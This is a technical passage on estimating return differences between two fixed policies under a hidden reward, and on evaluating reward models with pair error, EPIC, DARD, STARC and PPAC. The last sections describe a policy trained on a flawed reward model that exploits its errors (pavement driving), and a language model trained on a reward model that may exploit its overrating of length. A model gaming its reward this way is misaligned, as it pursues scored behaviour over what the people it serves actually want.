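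They also used the method to train recommendation policies for a short-video platform. In a live test, the policy trained on the difference raised the reward it was optimising by 0.14 to 0.32 percent. A conventionally trained policy gained 0.04 to 0.27 percent in a separate test. These intervals overlap, and the tests concern training, so the simulations are better evidence of how well the method compares two fixed policies.

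Such data include the rewards, while Anna's are hidden. The observer can still apply the idea by weighting visits instead of rewards to estimate each entry of d¹ − d². A more serious difference is that Jeunen and Ustimenko consider single decisions that don't affect the next situation, whereas a driver's decisions do.

Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) prove in *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* that studying only the differences between policies is not enough when decisions affect later states. In their example, two policies take the same first action and differ only in two rare states, which they reach with a combined probability of at most 3ε. One policy does well in the first of these states, and the other does well in the second. Which policy is better therefore depends on how often each state occurs, which is determined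 by the first step, even though the policies act identically there.

In this example, the amount of data needed to learn only the rewards where the policies differ stays below a fixed constant, however small ε is. Any reliable method still needs at least on the order of 1/ε trips, because it must also learn how often the states occur. The bound for estimating both returns separately grows as 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, these rates give 100 and 10,000 trips, before constants. Learning how often the states occur takes extra trips even when the rewards are known, so an observer testing candidate rewards one at a time needs them too.

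Narang and colleagues show that estimating differences is almost enough if the observer also knows how one reference policy behaves. For example, the observer can run program 2, count the states it visits, and get the transition probabilities from other data. The observer then calculates step by step how program 1's visits deviate from program 2's. The deviation at each step is the deviation carried over from earlier steps plus the deviation that program 1 adds by acting differently in states that program 2 visits. In the first Marseille example, program 2 is in a jam at the second step with probability 0.1. Overtaking instead of staying in lane raises this by 0.3, so program 1's probability is 0.4.

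This method suits a company that has been running program 2 in Marseille for years and is considering a slightly modified version. It offers less if one program always overtakes and the other always keeps its lane, because they act differently in every state. Narang and colleagues warn that their full algorithm, PERP, is too slow for most practical uses because it must go through every candidate policy, but this isn't a problem when there are only two. Their bound also includes a remainder of order 1/ε^(5/3), which they describe as lower-order, but in their example it grows faster than the 1/ε term. The proven saving there is therefore smaller than the comparison with 1/ε² suggests, although they don't claim that the remainder is unavoidable.

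### When shared randomness helps

In a simulator, the observer can also make the two returns vary together by giving both programs the same random events. Suppose program 1 always overtakes, and a modified version overtakes except in a jam, when it keeps its lane. With the transition probabilities and Anna's rewards from the first Marseille example, the variance of the difference is 0.108 per pair of trips if the observer simulates the programs independently. If both programs get a jam on the same trips, the variance falls to 0.022, so about a fifth as many trips give the same precision.

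For the original pair of policies, which differ in every state, sharing the random numbers reduces the variance by only 8 percent. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a simulated economy, where reusing random seeds helped when the paired outcomes were positively correlated and was equivalent to independent runs when they were uncorrelated.

The correlation also depends on the reward. Suppose a driver likes overtaking only on a clear road and keeping lane only in a jam. The same jam then lowers program 1's return and raises program 2's. With rewards of 0 and 1, sharing random numbers increases the variance of the difference by 36 percent. An observer who doesn't know the reward should therefore check the variance under the rewards that give m and M before relying on paired runs.

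Using the same seed doesn't guarantee that the programs get the same events. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains the problem for simulated epidemics, where one generator often supplies all the random numbers in order. If an intervention changes who gets infected, later events receive different numbers from those in the baseline run, so the two runs are no longer matched. In a traffic simulator, one extra draw while program 1 overtakes could change every later car. Tying each random number to a particular event, such as whether a given cyclist turns left at a given time, keeps the number the same whatever the program has done before.

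## Testing a reward model already in hand

The observer often starts with a reward model, a learned function that scores driving, rather than with Anna's feedback. The company in Marseille may have bought one or trained its own. The observer can use the model to score recorded trips by both programs and subtract the average totals to get a return difference, but then has to decide whether to believe it.

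### The direct test

If the observer also has feedback from Anna, and therefore a range [m, M], the test is short. The model is a surrogate, a reward r used in place of the hidden reward r*. Its pair error is |ΔJ(r) − ΔJ(r*)|, the size of its mistake about these two programs. Let x = ΔJ(r) be the model's answer. The true difference could be at either end of the range, so the worst-case pair error is

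max(M − x, x − m).

Lazzati and Metelli use this expression in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* to prove Rob-ReL's guarantee. They note that the algorithm can estimate the worst-case error of any proposed answer, not only its own.

In the road experiment, the range was [−0.62, 1.02]. A reward model that estimated 0.9 could be wrong by as much as 1.52. This worst-case error is half the width of the range (0.82), which only more feedback can reduce, plus the distance from the model's estimate to the midpoint (0.70). If another model had a worst-case error of 0.9, replacing it with a better one could reduce that error by at most 0.08, so the observer would do better to ask Anna more questions.

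A model that fits all of Anna's feedback can still do badly on this test. Its answer may be anywhere between m and M, so it can be off by as much as M − m = 1.64.

The test proves a reward model wrong when the model's estimate falls outside the range of possible true differences. The true difference is at most 1.02, so a model that estimates 1.5 is off by at least 0.48. The test can't refute an estimate inside the range, because it might be exactly right.

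A model with a smaller worst-case pair error can still lead to a decision that risks a larger loss. A model that outputs −0.1 is wrong by at most 1.12, while one that outputs 0.9 is wrong by at most 1.52. But the first model leads the company to install program 2 and risk a loss of 1.02, whereas the decision based on the second risks a loss of only 0.62.

### Judging the reward by the policy it produces

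Without a feasible set, researchers have usually tested a reward model by training a policy to maximise it and checking how that policy behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a good reward can fail this test because the training went wrong, and a bad one can pass because the policy never reaches the states where the reward is mistaken.

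In the paper's three-state example, the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks C above B. A policy trained on the model still goes to A, so the model passes the training test perfectly. If A becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the worst state. The model can also misrank two fixed programs while A is reachable. If program 1 ends in B and program 2 ends in C, the model ranks program 2 higher.

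Comparing the two reward functions entry by entry is no better. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant changes its entries but not its preferences between policies. A tiny reward and its negative have almost identical entries, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders. Researchers therefore looked for distances that ignore differences that don't affect how policies are ranked. The three best known were defined for endless trips in which a reward n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount γ is below 1.

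### EPIC and DARD

Gleave and colleagues call their distance EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The calculation has two steps. The first removes potential shaping, which with discounting adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) − E[R(s, A, S′)] + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the researcher chooses. The second term subtracts the average reward for leaving s. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by 1, it also lowers this average by 1, and the two changes cancel. The third term likewise cancels shaping at s′, and the last term removes any constant.

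The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that agree up to scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The transition probabilities don't appear anywhere in the calculation. Gleave and colleagues wanted this, because the reward may later be used in a different environment. They prove that if the hidden reward and the surrogate are close, the best policy for the surrogate loses little under the hidden reward. The bound on the loss is

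16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the hidden reward's entries, and K grows when the chosen transitions cover the policies' actual driving poorly. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For an environment as small as Lazzati and Metelli's toy road (12 states, 3 actions) with γ = 0.8, the bound becomes 34,560 × ‖R‖D. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 5 there, so the bound is informative only when D is tiny.

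In *STARC*, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) extend this result to any two policies, which makes it relevant to Anna. But they also prove that EPIC fails the requirement they consider more useful, a bound proportional to the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. That gap can be very small even when the entries of the reward are very large.

In an invented example, overtaking from any state leaves the road clear with probability 0.6 and leads into a jam with probability 0.4. The hidden reward and the surrogate both give 40 for overtaking that leaves the road clear, −60 for overtaking that leads into a jam, and 0 for keeping lane. The amounts for overtaking average zero, so they don't affect a comparison of policies. The hidden reward also adds 1 for each overtaking, while the surrogate subtracts 1, so the hidden reward favours whichever policy overtakes more and the surrogate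 favours the other. EPIC correlates the rewards transition by transition, where the shared values of 40 and −60 are much larger than the added or subtracted 1. With uniform distributions over two states and two actions, the EPIC distance is 0.014, which looks like near-perfect agreement.

EPIC also lacks the kind of lower bound Skalse and colleagues want. They prove that two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance even if they rank all policies identically in every environment.

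Wulfe and colleagues proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) in 2022. It keeps EPIC's two steps but draws the next states in the first step from the environment's transition probabilities, which puts more weight on transitions that can happen. Wulfe and colleagues prove no bound on the loss. Skalse and colleagues give a counterexample with three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle, whatever the agent does. Two rewards are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones, so every policy earns zero under both, yet their DARD distance is positive.

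### STARC

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between rewards. Each member standardises the rewards, divides each one by its size, and measures how far apart the results are. Standardising removes shaping and averages over next states using the environment's probabilities, which would have eliminated the misleading 40 and −60.

One convenient way to standardise starts from a fixed policy π, for example one that picks actions at random. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s under π. The standardised reward is then

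E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

or how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Shaping shifts both sides of this comparison equally.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove bounds in both directions. If the surrogate ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then the loss from using π₂ is

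J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d,

where all returns are under the hidden reward, d is the distance and U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. Conversely, for any two rewards there is some pair of policies on which following the surrogate loses at least a fixed multiple of d, again relative to the achievable range. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only by bounded factors.

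Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can give such a lower bound in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, they argue, all policies earn the same and nothing can be lost. This doesn't contradict the STARC bound, because a STARC distance is specific to one environment and has to be recalculated for another. So the company has to calculate it for Marseille.

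In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues measured how well each distance correlated with regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance most similar to them in construction. Changing how EPIC measures size and distance reduced its correlation to 0.052. The experiment considered regret only for optimal policies, so it didn't test how well any distance predicts errors in comparing two mediocre policies.

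In larger environments the distance has to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far too high. Skalse and colleagues estimated it for several rewards on a simulated robot arm. A shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance is 0, was estimated at 0.90. A reward with an added second target was estimated at 1.26, a random reward at 1.38 and the negative of the true reward at 1.71. The order is right, but an observer who saw only the 0.90 could easily reject a perfect model. Skalse and colleagues suspect that the method turns all noise into positive distance.

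### Where distance and pair error disagree

Even an exactly calculated STARC distance can't replace the pair error. In the first Marseille example, program 1 always overtakes, program 2 always keeps its lane, and Anna prefers program 1 by 0.17. We consider two surrogates for her reward.

| | Anna's reward | Halved surrogate | Jam-loving surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear, overtake | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
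| jammed, overtake | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| clear, keep lane | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| jammed, keep lane | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| ΔJ, program 1 minus program 2 | 0.17 | 0.085 | 0.17 |

The halved surrogate ranks every pair of policies as Anna does. Its STARC distance is 0, but its pair error is 0.085, which is half of the quantity the observer wanted to know.

The jam-loving surrogate has a pair error of exactly 0 because its two mistakes cancel for these programs. But it misranks program 1 against a third program that overtakes on a clear road and keeps its lane in a jam. Anna prefers program 3 by 0.12, while the surrogate scores program 1 higher by 0.04.

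The STARC distance for these short trips is calculated here with the random policy as π and no discounting. Under Anna's reward, the standardised values of overtaking are 0.0475 at the first step, 0.10 on a clear road at the second and −0.15 in a jam. Under the surrogate they are 0.035, 0.05 and 0.05. The values for keeping lane are the same with the sign reversed. Once each list is scaled to length 1, the distance between them is 1.45. Opposite rewards are 2 apart and unrelated ones about 1.41, so by this measure the surrogate is about as far from Anna's reward as an unrelated reward would be, although it gives the exact answer to the company's question.

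The halved surrogate gets away with its error because the calculation divides by size. Leaving out that division gives a distance that does limit the pair error. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the signed error on two policies is the first policy's return minus the second's under the reward r − r*. The largest error over all possible pairs is therefore

max J(r − r*) − min J(r − r*),

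which backward induction finds by solving two planning problems. For the halved surrogate this is 0.16, and for the jam-loving one it is 0.22. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same expression, applied to a standardised reward, is a legitimate measure of its size, and they offer it as one choice for the scaling step.

A distance that covers all policies is mainly useful when the observer doesn't yet know which programs the company will consider.

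### Testing without the hidden reward

A more basic limitation for Anna is that EPIC, DARD and STARC measure the distance to the hidden reward, so whoever computes them has to know that reward. Researchers can use them on benchmarks because they wrote the true reward themselves.

Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways around this. One is to collect a lot of human data once, build a good substitute for the hidden reward, and compare new models with that. Because EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, a model's distance from the hidden reward is at most its distance from the substitute plus the substitute's distance from the hidden reward. The other is to compare many reward models with one another, since a large group of models that agree is more likely to be right if different methods produced them. This second approach is weak when the problem is partial identifiability. Ten methods trained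 on recordings of the late driver could all produce models that reward speed, because they share the same gap in the data.

At the AAAI conference in 2026, Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, proposed a test that needs only comparisons of trips. They call it the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, or PPAC. It assumes that all the preferred trips come from one driver who is optimal under the hidden reward, and all the rejected trips from another, worse driver. The procedure is as follows:

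1. Estimate from the preferred trips how good each action is if the expert takes over afterwards.
2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected driver.
3. Shift that policy step by step towards the actions with higher estimated value. This produces a chain of policies from worst to best.
4. Calculate each policy's return under the reward model being tested, and compare the resulting ranking with the order of the chain.

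The score is a rank correlation that ranges from 1 when the two orders are the same to −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Wang and colleagues tested it on a grid puzzle, where an agent must fetch a key and open a door, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They compared the score with STARC, which had access to the true reward, and with TAC, a 2025 measure by Muslimani and colleagues that checks whether the reward model is consistent with pairwise preferences.

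| Reward model | PPAC, puzzle | PPAC, robot | TAC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| True reward plus shaping | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Constant (puzzle) or random (robot) | −0.94 | −0.93 | −1 |

PPAC separates the flawed rewards from the good ones, whereas TAC gives a perfect score to every reward except the useless one. Wang and colleagues count this against TAC, but it is less of a fault for an observer comparing two fixed programs. The reward with a large bonus for a second goal ranks the good driver above the bad one, just as the surrogate that rewards jam ranks programs 1 and 2 correctly. PPAC gives this reward a lower score because of how it ranks the policies between the good driver and the bad one.

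The estimated STARC distances were again wrong for shaped rewards. In the puzzle, the estimated distance between the true reward and its shaped copy was 1.32. The exact distance is 0, so this looks like the sampling problem that Skalse and colleagues had reported. The estimates also placed the constant reward closer to the true reward than either of the rewards with a second goal.

It's harder to accept that the chain of policies is guaranteed to improve under the hidden reward. The guarantee requires the exact values from the first step of the procedure. Wang and colleagues accept that demonstrations don't determine the reward, but they rely on earlier work to recover these values from demonstrations. But in a one-step problem, an action's value is its reward, so recovering the values would also recover the reward.

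Suppose an expert always picks the left of three lanes. The hidden reward is 1 for left, 0 for middle and 0.9 for right, but the estimated reward is 1, 0.9 and 0, which explains the expert's choices equally well. The rejected driver picks left 2 percent of the time and each of the other lanes 49 percent, earning 0.46 on average under the hidden reward. One step of the procedure (with step size α = 0.5) moves most of the probability to the middle lane, which lowers that average to 0.16. The test would then penalise a reward model for correctly scoring the new policy lower.

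In the two experiments, the true reward scored 0.98 and 0.99, so the chains were almost perfectly ordered. Wang and colleagues say that the guarantee weakens when data are scarce, and that a high score shows only that a reward is adequate within what the trips cover. A low PPAC score gives the company a reason to examine the model more closely. A high score from trips in Lyon is weak evidence that the model correctly ranks two programs in Marseille that may not resemble any policy in the chain.

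### Fixed programs and optimised programs

The usual way to check a learned reward is to measure its average error on data held back from training. Skalse and colleagues object that a low error guarantees accuracy only on that kind of data, and that a policy trained on the reward will encounter different situations.

Suppose a reward model is exact except that it gives 1 for driving on the pavement, which is really worth 0. Legal driving earns up to 0.8 per step. If pavement driving makes up one step in 1,000 of the test data, the model's average error is only 0.001. But a policy trained to maximise this reward drives on the pavement whenever it can. On a five-step trip, it earns 5 according to the model and 0 in reality, when legal driving could have earned 4.

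If two existing programs each use the pavement on at most one step in 1,000, the model overestimates each return by at most 0.005, so the pair error is also at most 0.005. In general, the pair error can't exceed the number of steps times the sum of the model's average absolute errors on the two programs' own trips. Training a program on the model's reward steers it toward the model's mistakes, but those mistakes affect a comparison of fixed programs only as often as the programs already encounter them.

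This protection disappears if one of the programs was trained on the same reward model. That program will have learned to collect the undeserved rewards and will score higher because of them. Selecting from many candidates has a milder version of the same effect. If 1,000 programs are equally good and the model's errors about them are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring one will score about 0.32 above the average. The observer should find out how the company arrived at its two programs, and judge them with feedback or a reward model that played no part in producing them.

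### Reward models as judges of two language models

Developers of language models train reward models on human comparisons of answers. They can also use a reward model to estimate which of two language models, A and B, people would prefer. In the terms used for Anna, a trip has one step, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. The return difference is the average reward-model score of A's answers minus the average for B's.

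People usually give feedback by comparing two answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change these comparisons, so they leave a constant undetermined for each prompt. The constants cancel if both language models answer the same prompts. If the models answer different prompts, a difference in their average scores may reflect only the prompts.

A reward model can agree with people on most individual comparisons and still prefer the wrong policy overall. Suppose people prefer A's answer on 55 percent of prompts, and the reward model agrees with them on 80 percent. If it errs equally often whichever answer people prefer, it prefers A on 53 percent of prompts and correctly ranks A higher. If all its errors favour B, perhaps because B writes longer answers and the reward model overrates length, it prefers A on only 35 percent and wrongly ranks B higher.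 The second pattern is a particular risk when B was trained on the same reward model.

The observer can check the reward model directly against human judgments. About 400 comparisons on randomly chosen prompts are enough to estimate A's win rate to within five percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. The win rate doesn't measure the return difference, because A can win narrowly on most prompts and lose badly on the rest. But if people and the reward model disagree about which policy wins, the observer should read the prompts on which they differ before using the reward model's estimate.
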